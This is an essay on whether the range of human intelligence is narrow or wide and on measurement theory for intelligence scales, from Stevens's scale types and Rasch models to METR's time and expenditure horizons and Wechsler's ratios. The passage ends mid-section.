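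Alexander also compared brain volumes. In a sample of 46 European-American men, they ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimps have 275 to 500. He says that the largest and smallest human brains are about as far apart as the smallest human brain and a chimp's, but on his own figures the first gap is smaller, at 450 cubic centimetres against 550 to 775. He expects volume to understate how much people differ, because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller. But he has no estimate of by how much, and he admits that a range as wide as he suggests still feels as though it can't be true.

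To make a wide human range seem less strange, Alexander suggests that humans may be to intelligence what whales are to size. Whales account for most of the variation in size among animals, and the difference in weight between a bacterium and an elephant is smaller than the difference between two subspecies of blue whale. By his account, once a way of life evolved in which great size was useful and possible, animals became enormously bigger within a few million years.

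The whale analogy supports a wide range only if we compare weights by subtracting them. Two blue whales can differ by more tonnes than an elephant weighs, but one is at most a few times heavier than the other, whereas an elephant is more than a billion billion times heavier than a bacterium. The range among whales is therefore narrow if we compare ratios. The analogy shows that the range within one group of animals can be wide on a scale of differences, but the dispute is about whether intelligence should be measured on such a scale.

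### If the range is wide, is intelligence easy to scale up?

Alexander finds this explanation partly comforting. It implies that if AI improves steadily, it will take a long time to cross the human range in common sense, scientific planning and political skill, as it did in chess.

Alexander worried that if evolution carried our ancestors so far beyond the other apes in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. An AI might improve slowly until it reached some critical level, then very quickly as its owners gave it more of whatever it runs on. He noted that AI in 2017 didn't behave like this, since a better chess engine or self-driving car still took a lot of work. He wasn't sure the explanation was right, but he couldn't think of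 another reason for the human range to be so large.

In an interview with Filan, Grace gives another explanation of the human leap that avoids this conclusion. She asks us to imagine that programmers have spent decades improving chess programs, and then someone writes a program for "shmess", a game much like chess. Performance at shmess would leap from nothing to excellent, although nearly all the work had gone into chess. Similarly, evolution may have gradually improved apes' mental skills for other purposes before humans began to use those skills for something new. Grace also suggests that culture may explain much of the leap. In that case, an AI that became good at communicating might share in human knowledge, but would struggle to get far ahead of everyone else through that skill alone.

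## The case that there is no single scale

Some people think the question of whether the human range is narrow or wide has no answer, for two separate reasons. First, even if all minds could be ranked from least to most intelligent, nothing would determine how far apart to place them. Second, they argue, minds can't be put in a single ranking.

### The same facts in different units

Imagine two physicists. Ben produces one important result in a decade and Anna produces a hundred. Someone who thinks the human range is narrow can say that Anna is slightly more able than Ben, and that results in physics are very sensitive to ability. Someone who thinks it is wide can say that Anna is vastly more able, and that results are proportional to ability. Here are both physicists, and a mouse, scored in both ways:

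| | Important results per decade | Ability, narrow scoring | Ability, wide scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | practically none | 0 | practically 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Anna | 100 | 102 | 100 |
| How results depend on ability | | each extra point means ten times the results | results equal ability |

In the narrow scoring, the gap between Ben and Anna is 2 percent of the distance from the mouse to Anna. In the wide scoring it is 99 percent. But the two scorings agree about everything that Ben and Anna have ever done, and anyone can convert a narrow score *a* into a wide score *b*:

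*b* = 10^(*a* − 100).

No further information about the physicists' results would favour one scoring over the other. Earthquake size is ambiguous in the same way. A magnitude 8 earthquake is two points above a magnitude 6 and releases about a thousand times as much energy.

The narrow description is plausible because small advantages do sometimes produce huge differences in results. The open problems in physics are the ones that everybody so far has failed to solve, so a person who is slightly better than everybody else may solve several. In *General capability*, a forum essay about measuring AI, Lewis (2026) gives the example of the footballer Zinedine Zidane, who did not run ten times as fast as other professionals or kick the ball ten times as hard. Yet the best players are ahead of the rest by orders of magnitude in earnings and championships. Lewis leaves open whether Zidane was a hundred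 times better or only slightly better in a sport where the winners take nearly everything.

The choice of scoring makes no difference while we are only describing people, but it matters when we extrapolate beyond them. Suppose a machine is as far above Anna as Anna is above Ben. In the narrow scoring, its ability is 104 and it produces 10,000 important results per decade, while in the wide scoring, its ability is 199 and it produces 199 results.

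Forecasts have the same problem. Suppose AI gains the same number of points every year and took one year to go from a narrow score of 98 to Ben's 100. On the narrow scale, it will match Anna a year later. But a narrow score of 98 is a wide score of 0.01, so on the wide scale AI gained 0.99 points that year and has 99 left to reach Anna, which will take a hundred years at the same pace. The claim that AI improves steadily is therefore about a particular scale, and we can test it only by looking at how AI develops, not by studying Ben and Anna more closely.

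The forum post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that IQ corresponds to the logarithm of effective compute. The range of human IQs, about 90 points, then covers close to two orders of magnitude, which the post describes as surprisingly wide. It also concludes that an IQ of 3000, a number people sometimes mention in these debates, may be out of reach even for a civilisation that used all the energy of its star. On this scale, an IQ of 3000 would take about 64 orders of magnitude more effective compute than an IQ of 100. If IQ points were instead proportional to results, someone with an IQ of 3000 would do the work of thirty average people, or about as much as a medium-sized office.

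Lewis makes the point about a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes were units of ability, this one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step in ability, and the update is about 1.3 such steps. But he accepts that the numbers fit either reading and that the choice between them is a matter of taste.

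However, relabelling applies only to ability scores, not to the number of genetic changes between two brains, the computing power used in training, or the years before a machine overtakes the best physicist. If we state the fast-crossing claim in years, its truth doesn't depend on how we score Ben and Anna.

Lewis also thinks we can sometimes tell which of two gaps is larger without units. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and hardly anyone would deny that the second gap is much larger. Yudkowsky makes this kind of claim with his drawing, which puts the village idiot much closer to Einstein than to a mouse. But Hofstadter saw the same drawing and thought Einstein belonged far from the village idiot, so our sense of which gap is larger is much less reliable here than for democracy.

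### Minds that do not line up

Relabelling changes the distances between minds but not their order. The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected the order too. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he objected that Bostrom's book graphs intelligence as if it were loudness in decibels, with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other, which makes it easy to imagine turning the volume up further. In a version on his own site, The Technium, he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension.

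The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel develop the argument much further in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. To turn this into one number, someone has to sort all possible goals and environments into types, decide how much each type counts, and add up the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any way of doing this is arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different figure.

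The weights given to different skills can change who scores higher overall. Suppose a program scores 9 at arithmetic and 3 at planning, while a person scores 4 and 7. If both skills count equally, the program has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. If planning counts double, the person has the higher average, 6 to 5.

People naturally weight abilities in ways that favor humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that we can't detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and that nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea. A test that ignored all this would be unfair to dolphins. Even among human abilities, it isn't clear whether seeing and grasping objects belong in the same total as solving verbal puzzles, and leaving them out would exclude a large part of what human minds do. IQ tests don't supply the weights either. At best, their scores correlate with broader abilities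 in humans, and language models can already beat the human average on them without having the rest of a person's abilities.

If intelligence were a line, any AI that went from below us to above us would have to pass through the human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence has a well-defined top or well-defined levels below it. They expect AI to develop a broad range of abilities without ever being humanlike overall. On this view, there is no particular moment when AI enters or leaves the human range.

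Some minds can still be compared without any weights. A ranks above B only if A is at least as good as B at everything and better at something. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order. Relabelling doesn't change the ranking, because it depends only on who is ahead at each task, not on how far ahead they are. But it leaves most pairs of minds unranked, because each is better than the other at something. If the village idiot juggles better than Einstein, Einstein does not rank above him. A chimp probably chooses a route through the treetops better than any of us, so people don't rank above chimps either.

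*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, uses a comparison like this to define superintelligence without a single scale. Every person and every machine has a profile of abilities, and an AI is superintelligent if its profile dominates every human profile and every mixture of them. Bostrom's definition is looser, requiring only that a system greatly exceed people in "virtually all" domains of interest. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates Bostrom's definition with an imaginary superintelligence that is ahead of a human in 17 of 20 domains, and compares it with a "savant" that is ahead in only two, as a pocket calculator might be. In the strict partial order, neither system ranks above the human.

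### How uneven is AI?

The case against a single scale is stronger the more uneven AI's abilities are. The forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* describes a 2025 test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for a text of exactly 269 words and wrote 401. The same model could write computer code and speak dozens of languages. The post's author couldn't imagine any upbringing that would produce a human like that, and concluded that people and AI can't share a one-dimensional scale.

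Commenters replied that examples like this soon go out of date. One gave the 269-word task to o3, a newer OpenAI model, and it succeeded. The author had also cited the model's trouble with a Pokémon game, then learned that it had finished the game. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a strange mistake on one task is weak evidence about a system's general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, for example, and we don't conclude from this that they are stupid.

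Another commenter agreed that AI's abilities are uneven but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. In that case, a single line would describe the overall trend well enough. I think this is a good defence of the drawing as a simplification, but it assumes a fast crossing, so nobody can use the drawing as evidence for one.

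People's scores on different mental tests correlate fairly well, which is why psychologists can extract a general factor, g. The forum post *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* attributes this largely to our shared design. Nearly everyone can see, remember, use language and pursue simple goals, while an AI system may lack any of these abilities.

AI systems built in similar ways also share a pattern of strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight groups of abilities for several systems and found that their profiles had much the same shape at different overall levels. Language and factual memory were generally among the strongest abilities, and planning actions and keeping track of objects were among the weakest. Lewis adds that the common factor among people correlates poorly with the common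 factor among AI models. He imagines a bat scientist who finds that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious biosonar.

There may therefore be one reasonably good line for people and another for language models, pointing in different directions. The human range lies along the first, while most measures of AI progress track movement along the second. Saying that AI is about to pass through the human range in general ability requires assuming that the two lines are close enough to treat as one.

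Some researchers do believe in a single scale, a view that *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) calls intelligence realism. It holds that one universal process constitutes intelligence in every system, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. One example is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which assumes that success in different environments can be added up. Realists can also point out that AI improves smoothly at language, reasoning and image tasks as developers scale it up. If they are right, scientists could discover the weights that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call arbitrary. But many separate abilities would also improve together if they all benefited from the same extra computing power, and smooth improvement doesn't show how much each ability should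 count.

### Larger than a person

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) is a parody that gives seven arguments that no machine will ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning because there is no agreed measure of largeness. A machine might match us in height, volume or weight, and people vary in all three. The newsletter AGI Friday quotes this argument in *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* and dismisses the objection that intelligence has many dimensions as a quibble, since a baby at some point becomes smarter than a chimp, even though it may be hard to name the day.

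The newsletter's author first defined human-level AI as AI that is no longer worse than people in any way we can identify, then noticed that adult humans may not meet the same standard when compared with chimps. The revised argument is about power. Humans can irrigate deserts and drive a car on the Moon, and chimps survive because we let them, even though they may be better than us at some things. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped with the argument, still expects even very capable AI to do some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for the AI itself. He thinks this would make a catastrophe look weirder than most stories about AI, but would not rule one out.

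Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar reply in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say it is hard to tell which of two siblings is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but silly to insist they are equally smart if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand.

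This reply considerably weakens the argument from arbitrary weights. If all the leads are the same size, the single skill can decide the total only if it counts for more than the other two thousand together. A critic can still object to how the skills are counted, since splitting arithmetic into two thousand skills would put a calculator ahead. So the lead has to hold under any sensible way of dividing skills and include skills that matter in practice, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect of AI. Arguments that AI will rapidly improve itself may also hold without a single scale. A commenter on *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* thinks that treating intelligence as a bundle of abilities makes them only "slightly weaker".

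None of these replies successfully defends the claim that the human range is narrow. To return to the example of size, a large excavator is larger than any person by any ordinary measure, whether height, weight or bulk. But whether the range of human sizes is narrow depends on the measure. Most adults are between 1.5 and 2 metres tall, a factor of 1.3, while their weights might run from 45 to 180 kilograms, a factor of four. In the same way, an AI could be far ahead of everyone at almost everything that matters even if nobody can say how wide the range of general human intelligence is.

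Asking how wide the human range is still makes sense for a single task, if the task has meaningful units. Sprinting speed, for example, can be compared across people without choosing how to weight different tasks.

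## Scales with a true zero

We can compare any two sprinters because speed has equal units and a true zero. An extra metre per second is the same amount of speed for every runner, and zero means standing still. Psychologists were debating whether any measure of the mind has these properties long before anyone placed Einstein and a mouse on the same scale of intelligence.

In 1932 the British Association, a scientific society, appointed a committee to decide whether it is possible to measure human sensation. Its 19 members debated for seven years and did not agree. One of them held that a law linking the strength of a sensation to the strength of its cause means nothing until somebody explains how to add two sensations together. The committee's test case was a scale of loudness that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to design. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of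 Measurement*, replied that the members really disagreed about the word "measurement". In his view, anyone who assigns numbers to things by a consistent rule is measuring, and the useful question is what kind of scale the rule produces. He told the kinds apart by how much we can change the numbers without spoiling the scale:

| Scale | Changes it survives | Stevens's examples | What we can say with it |
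|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | swapping any number for any other | numbers on football shirts | these two are different |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | this one is harder |
| Interval | multiplying by a constant, adding a constant | Celsius, calendar dates | this gap is twice that gap |
| Ratio | multiplying by a constant | length, weight, counts, periods of time | this one is twice that one |

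Later theorists turned this into a test for statements. Roberts, quoted in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, calls a statement meaningful if no change the scale allows can turn it from true to false.

Yudkowsky's example of a clinical thermometer shows how the test works. A thermometer that covers 35 to 42°C has a range of 7 degrees, which is 17 percent of its top reading. In Fahrenheit the same thermometer runs from 95 to 107.6, and its range is 12 percent of the top reading. Both percentages depend on where somebody happened to put the zero, so neither gives any information about heat. Physicists later found a lowest possible temperature. Counting from there, the range is about 2 percent of the top reading in any unit, so it really is narrow.

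The claim that the human range is 5 percent of the scale fails the test if we only know the order of minds. Suppose a mouse scores 0, the village idiot 95 and Einstein 100, so the human range is 5 percent of the distance from the mouse to Einstein. Squaring every score keeps the order but makes the range about 10 percent, and raising every score to the tenth power makes it about 40 percent. On an interval scale the figure would stay at 5 percent, because changing the units multiplies both distances by the same factor. But a claim about the distance from zero intelligence to Einstein also needs a true zero, and a claim about the whole scale needs a maximum.

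Dzhafarov points out that a "meaningless" statement becomes meaningful once we state its hidden constants, so we can repair almost any of these statements. "Twice as hot as yesterday" is vague, but "twice as many Celsius degrees above the freezing point of water" is either true or false. Similarly, someone could say that the human range is 5 percent of the distance from mouse to Einstein in points on a named test. That would be a clear claim about the test, but we would still need a reason to care about its points.

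Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones. He saw no need to define zero intelligence because he thought the human traits psychologists measure usually vary little between people compared with their distance from zero, as everyday temperatures do. He therefore assumed that the human range is narrow, and gave no evidence for it. Velleman and Wilkinson complain in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people still use his classification of scales to choose statistical methods without answering objections that date back to its introduction.

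### Brain size has a true zero, and that isn't enough

In a Slate Star Codex post, Alexander said the closest thing he found to a real measure of intelligence was the encephalization quotient. It is a ratio scale, since an animal with no brain scores zero, but he couldn't tell from it whether the step from mouse to chimp or the step from chimp to human is larger.

A true zero makes both comparisons meaningful, so the test for meaningful statements doesn't settle whether to compare the steps by ratio or by difference. If we double every score, as if we had picked a different reference animal, the first step is still larger as a ratio and the second is still larger as a difference.

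For some senses, experiments settled which comparison to use. Ernst Weber found in the nineteenth century that people notice proportional changes in a stimulus. Gustav Fechner concluded that each doubling of a stimulus adds the same amount of sensation, as Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025) explain in *The History of Educational Measurement*. Alexander had no such law linking brain size to intelligence. A brain size of zero also refers to an absence of tissue, not to a measured zero of intelligence, and the quotient is a rough guide to ability even among animals. A commenter on his essay puts the dolphin quotient at about 4, well above that of chimps.

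### IQ and Thurstone's search for a zero

The bell curve behind IQ scores goes back to Francis Galton. He reasoned that a trait like height follows a bell curve because it is the sum of many small accidents of inheritance, and he assumed the same of mental traits. If he was right, each IQ point is an equal step in ability and IQ is an interval scale. Stevens's 1959 table of scale types, as reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists standard scores such as IQ among the interval scales, but with a question mark.

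IQ has no true zero. A score of 0 is 6.7 SDs below the average, a rank that about one person in 76 billion would hold on a bell curve. That person would probably be the least able who has ever lived, but could still be far cleverer than a mouse. Galton understood this problem, remarking that a man with blurred vision would be priceless in a nation of the blind but could hardly earn a living anywhere else.

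Ranks within one group also make it hard to compare different groups, such as children of seven and eight. The psychologist Edward Thorndike placed school grades on one scale by assuming that children in every grade are equally spread out. L. L. Thurstone, another psychologist, objected in *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales* that this spread, which served as the unit of measurement, "fluctuates from one age to another."

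His alternative, which he called absolute scaling, first appeared in 1925. Thurstone, in *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, worked with the answers of 3,000 London schoolchildren to the questions of Alfred Binet's intelligence test. He assumed that ability at each age follows a bell curve. Some 39.1 percent of the seven-year-olds could answer question 40, which puts it 0.28 SDs above their average. Among the eight-year-olds, 68.2 percent could answer it, so for them it is 0.47 SDs below average. But it is the same question, with one difficulty, so both numbers must mark the same point on the scale. If *M* is the average ability at each age and *σ* is the SD, then

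*M*₇ + 0.28*σ*₇ = *M*₈ − 0.47*σ*₈.

Once we know the average and SD for the seven-year-olds, two unknowns are left, so two questions would be enough to find them. Thurstone had dozens, so he could check whether they agreed. He repeated the calculation for each pair of neighbouring ages from three to fourteen, and the questions agreed closely, with correlations above 0.97 for every pair. On the resulting scale, average ability was still rising as fast at 14 as at 9, and the spread between children grew as they got older.

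Thurstone's scale is "absolute" only in the sense that it doesn't depend on how the test is scored. For convenience, he set the zero at the average for children aged three and a half, and he used their standard deviation as his unit.

In 1928 Thurstone looked for a true zero of intelligence. The spread between children shrinks at younger ages, so he extended the trend to the point where the spread would vanish and took that point as zero intelligence. It fell around the time of birth. The extrapolation goes well below the ages of the youngest children with test scores, and it assumes that differences between people disappear exactly where ability does. Also, a mouse can find food and a newborn can't, so if newborns are at zero, this can't be the zero of a scale that includes mice.

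Such a scale is also hard to extend to other minds, because Thurstone could not place a question that everyone in a group answered correctly, or that nobody did. To link mice with people, we would need tasks that some but not all mice and chimps can do, and others that some but not all chimps and children can do. Both groups in each pair would have to find their shared tasks in roughly the same order of difficulty.

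### What the Rasch model fixes

Thurstone described a question by how well a group did on it. In the 1950s the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch wrote a model for one person and one question. The person has an ability *β*, the question has a difficulty *δ*, and the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = e^(*β* − *δ*) / (1 + e^(*β* − *δ*)).

A person whose ability *β* equals a question's difficulty *δ* has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73 percent when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88 percent when it is two units above. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(*β* − *δ*). So if Anna's ability is one unit above Ben's, her odds are about 2.7 times his on any question, easy or hard, because the question's difficulty cancels out. The person's ability cancels out in the same way when we compare two questions.

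Rasch wanted measurements to have this property, which he called specific objectivity. According to Engelhard's *Thorndike, Thurstone, and Rasch*, Thorndike corrected for differences between the averages of groups, Thurstone also corrected for differences between their spreads, and Rasch's model in effect adds a correction for each person. American researchers were developing similar models at about the same time, and these models are together called item response theory. Elo ratings work the same way, with an opponent in place of the question, and one Rasch unit is about 174 Elo points.

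Ability scales "have no zero point and no regular unit", according to *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*. Rasch's model supplies a unit but no zero, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty does not change its predictions.

We can get a zero by writing the model differently. Let *A* = e^*β* and *D* = e^*δ*. Then

*P* = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

and a person with *A* = 0 never succeeds at anything, while doubling *A* doubles the odds on every question. Both versions predict exactly the same answers. Now take the chess beginner at 800 Elo and the champion at 2800. In the first version they are 11.5 units apart on a line that has no bottom, so their gap is a vanishing part of the scale. In the second version, if the beginner has an *A* of 1, the champion has 100,000, and the gap between them is 99.999 percent of the distance from zero to the champion. The relabelling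 argument therefore applies even to a model that fits perfectly.

Comparing one gap with another is safer, and some IQ tests allow this by reporting scores in Rasch units as well as ranks. On one such scale, the average five-year-old scores about 452, the average ten-year-old 500 and the average adult about 520, with an SD of about 10.5 among adults. Adults with IQs of 55 and 145 are six SDs apart, or 63 points, which is nearly as much as the 68 points an average child gains between age five and adulthood. This comparison applies only to the kinds of question on the test.

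The model also has to fit the data. Thurstone had already noticed that success rises more steeply with age on some questions than on others. If it also rises more steeply with ability on some questions, Anna's advantage over Ben again depends on the question. For this reason, Frederic Lord, who worked on college admissions tests in the United States, gave each question its own steepness. With that change, the question no longer cancels out when two people are compared. Other critics doubt that psychologists have shown mental abilities to be quantities at all. Clauser and colleagues report that two of these critics called the failure to show this a "scientifically dire situation".

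### Counting words and milliseconds

Reaction time, digit span and vocabulary have proper units and true zeros. Digit span is how many digits a person can repeat after hearing them once, usually about seven. David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests are still in use, calculated the ratio between the best and worst scores on such measures.

Time and speed are both ratio scales, but choosing one over the other can change the relative gaps between people. Suppose three people press a button 200, 300 and 600 milliseconds after a light comes on. In time, the slowest is three times as far from the middle person as the fastest is. If we count presses per second instead, the three score 5, 3.3 and 1.7, and the middle person is halfway between the other two.

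The larger problem is that each of these scales measures only one part of intelligence. A vocabulary of 40,000 words is twice one of 20,000, but nobody knows whether it takes twice the verbal ability. Vocabulary size is therefore on a ratio scale as a count of words, but as a measure of verbal ability we can trust it only to rank people. Digit span has a similar limitation. Any phone can store billions of digits after one hearing, which makes the human range tiny by comparison, yet machines passed that range decades ago without becoming intelligent in any wider sense.

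### A formula for intelligence in general

In 2007 Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist behind the ideal agent AIXI, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a scale for any agent whatever. They called it universal intelligence:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, which could be a maze, a game of chess or a stock market. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates the environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer can simulate, and each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

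The scale has a true zero, because an agent that never earns any reward scores 0. Its units are equal in the sense that a given amount of weighted reward counts the same wherever the agent earns it. The scale also covers mice, people and machines, and they don't have to answer the same questions.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, an idealised computer that someone has to choose. Suppose a maze takes 10 bits on one machine and a trading game takes 13, so the maze counts eight times as much, and that these lengths are swapped on another machine. On the first machine, an agent that earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.3 in trading beats an agent with the opposite scores by 7.5 to 3.3 (in units of the smaller weight). On the second, it loses by the same score. Translating from one machine's language to another's adds at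 most a fixed number of bits, which is somewhat reassuring when programs are long, but the weights fall so steeply with length that short programs dominate the sum.

There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Researchers can only approximate it with a sample of environments that they have to choose.

### ADeLe: difficulty levels for AI

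More practical scales start from tasks that people and AI models both attempt. ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) covers 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, mostly taken from research on mental testing. It has difficulty levels for each, from 0 upwards. In spatial and physical reasoning, copying text between documents is level 0 because it needs none of the ability. Predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5.

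The developers then had a language model rate 16,108 questions from existing AI tests on every dimension, and checked a sample of its ratings against ratings by people. An AI model's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, as long as they are no harder in any other respect. The model's score doesn't change when other models take the test, unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many tests into one number.

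For most subjects, the scale defines level 1 as knowledge from elementary school, level 2 from middle school, level 3 from high school, level 4 from an undergraduate degree and level 5 from graduate study or beyond. Researchers have also placed real students on the scale, using 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of 13- and 14-year-olds. They defined a hypothetical student who can answer every question that at least a fifth of the real students got right, which is roughly what someone at the edge of the top fifth can do. Language models overtook this hypothetical student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on all seven groups of dimensions that allowed a comparison. Attempts to place the whole world's population on the same scales are still fragile.

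Most ADeLe levels are ordinal. Nobody has shown that the step from middle school to high school equals the step from an undergraduate degree to graduate study. AI progress over the years looks like a straight line on nearly all of these scales, but that may be due to how the developers spaced the levels.

The Volume dimension, by contrast, depends on how long a competent person would need for the task. Above the lowest levels, each step means about ten times as long, and level 5 starts at 16 hours. A linear rise in Volume therefore means that task length grows exponentially. But the test has no questions rated above 5 on any dimension, so the scores of the strongest models are extrapolations.

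### Time and money

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's researchers set a standard for each task and record only whether the model reaches it. The calculation resembles item response theory, except that a task's difficulty comes from this human time rather than from the pattern of answers.

Minutes have equal units and a true zero, but the number of minutes a task takes depends on who does it. A tax return might take an accountant an hour and a student two days, and most people could never finish a proof that takes a mathematician a week. METR chose skilled people as its reference, so a horizon of five hours compares the model with them and doesn't show where it stands among people in general. This scale can't measure the human range because it is defined by how long people take.

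Measuring tasks in hours also mixes difficulty with quantity, since copying out a telephone directory takes longer than solving many hard problems. Tasks that no human has completed have no length on this scale. The pass mark discards information too, because a model that just misses the standard counts the same as one that produces nonsense. The scale is also reaching its upper limit. METR notes that when the UK's AI Security Institute did not limit how much text its models could process, they succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon.

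In July 2026 METR proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon, for problems where people and AI agents can keep improving a score by spending more. It is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a human with the same money. If *s*ₐ(*x*) is the agent's score after spending *x* dollars and *s*ₕ(*x*) is the human's, the expenditure horizon is

the largest *x* for which *s*ₐ(*x*) ≥ *s*ₕ(*x*).

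The definition assumes that agents do well on small budgets and fall behind on larger ones, as they have in several tests. METR's researchers compare this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply but then has none left within reach, so paying for a second run doesn't double the harvest.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that a further 1 percent improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The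 agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which buys a 1.2 percent gain at the human rate.

Dollars are a good unit with an undisputed zero, but prices can change without any change in intelligence. If the contributors' wages doubled, the human curve would fall and the agents' horizons would rise, even though the agents were no more intelligent. Cheaper computer chips would also change the result, because experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks that errors in the human cost would probably not change the ranking of the models.

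The two contributors are also among the best people in the world at this task. An ordinary programmer might need ten times as long for the same 1 percent, and most people couldn't achieve it on any budget. The human range of costs on this problem therefore starts at $2,500 and has no upper limit.

The expenditure horizon has no finite value once agents beat people at every budget. For that case, METR suggests a simpler number, the human cost of reaching a given score divided by the agent's cost. If a person needs $2,400 and the agent $300, the ratio is eight, in dollars or any other currency. We can compare two people the same way. An engineer who needs 16 hours for the improvement is ten times as productive at it as one who needs 160, and that ratio is meaningful whether or not anyone can measure their intelligence.

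## How much people differ in measured performance

Researchers have collected ratios like the one between the two engineers for almost a century. Some found that the best people are only two or three times as good as the worst, and others found ratios of ten, a hundred or more. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured and whom they compared.

### Wechsler's small ratios

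The best evidence for a narrow range is *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), in which David Wechsler, the designer of intelligence tests, asked how far apart the least and most able people are. Stephenson (1936) described the method in a review. Wechsler found about ninety studies with usable measurements and large enough samples, which ranged from around 200 people to nearly 100,000. For each trait, he divided the value for the 999th person in every thousand by the value for the second. He left out the first and last person because the most extreme values are the most likely to be errors. He didn't calculate the range from the standard deviation because hardly any of his data followed a bell curve.

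| Trait | 999th person divided by 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Height (American soldiers) | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning task | 3.81 |

Stephenson was most impressed by how small the ratios are. They also tend to be larger for more complex traits, and the hard learning task has the largest ratio in the table.

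The essayist Gwern Branwen brought these figures into the debate about AI. Gwern saw no prior reason for the ratio to be two or three so often, rather than ten or a hundred, and knew of no quantitative explanation. Gwern took the pattern as a sign that all people are built much alike, at least compared with the full range from viruses to imaginary superintelligences that span a galaxy.

The ratio between two people depends on which quantity is measured. If two soldiers have the same shape and one is 1.28 times as tall as the other, the taller one weighs 1.28³ ≈ 2.1 times as much. Ratios of IQ scores are even more arbitrary, because IQ has no true zero. On today's scale, the second-lowest and second-highest scorers in a thousand people get about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If test publishers had set the average at 500 and the SD at 100, the same two people would score 212 and 788, a ratio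 of 3.7.

Wechsler's cut-off also excludes the people at issue in the argument about Einstein. One in a thousand of the world's population is about eight million people. For a trait that follows a bell curve, excluding them makes little difference at the top. If the ratio between the 999th and the second person is exactly two, the best person in a billion is only about 27 percent better than the best in a thousand. But most of Wechsler's traits didn't follow a bell curve, and on a very lopsided trait the missing eight million could include somebody a hundred times better.

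Stephenson agreed that people differ less than we imagine but thought Wechsler could have found much larger ratios if he had looked elsewhere. About 400 students a year took an intelligence test for entry to University College London. They had limited time for each question, so a slow student rarely finished any. By Wechsler's method their scores ran from 50 to 400, a ratio of eight, and Stephenson expected a more mixed group to give a ratio in the hundreds.

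A small difference in speed can produce that result. If the limit is 30 seconds per question and two students typically need 25 and 35 seconds, the faster student is only 1.4 times as fast but answers most of the questions, while the slower one answers very few. Wechsler's table compares speeds, whereas the results of Stephenson's exam are scores.

### Multiplying small ratios
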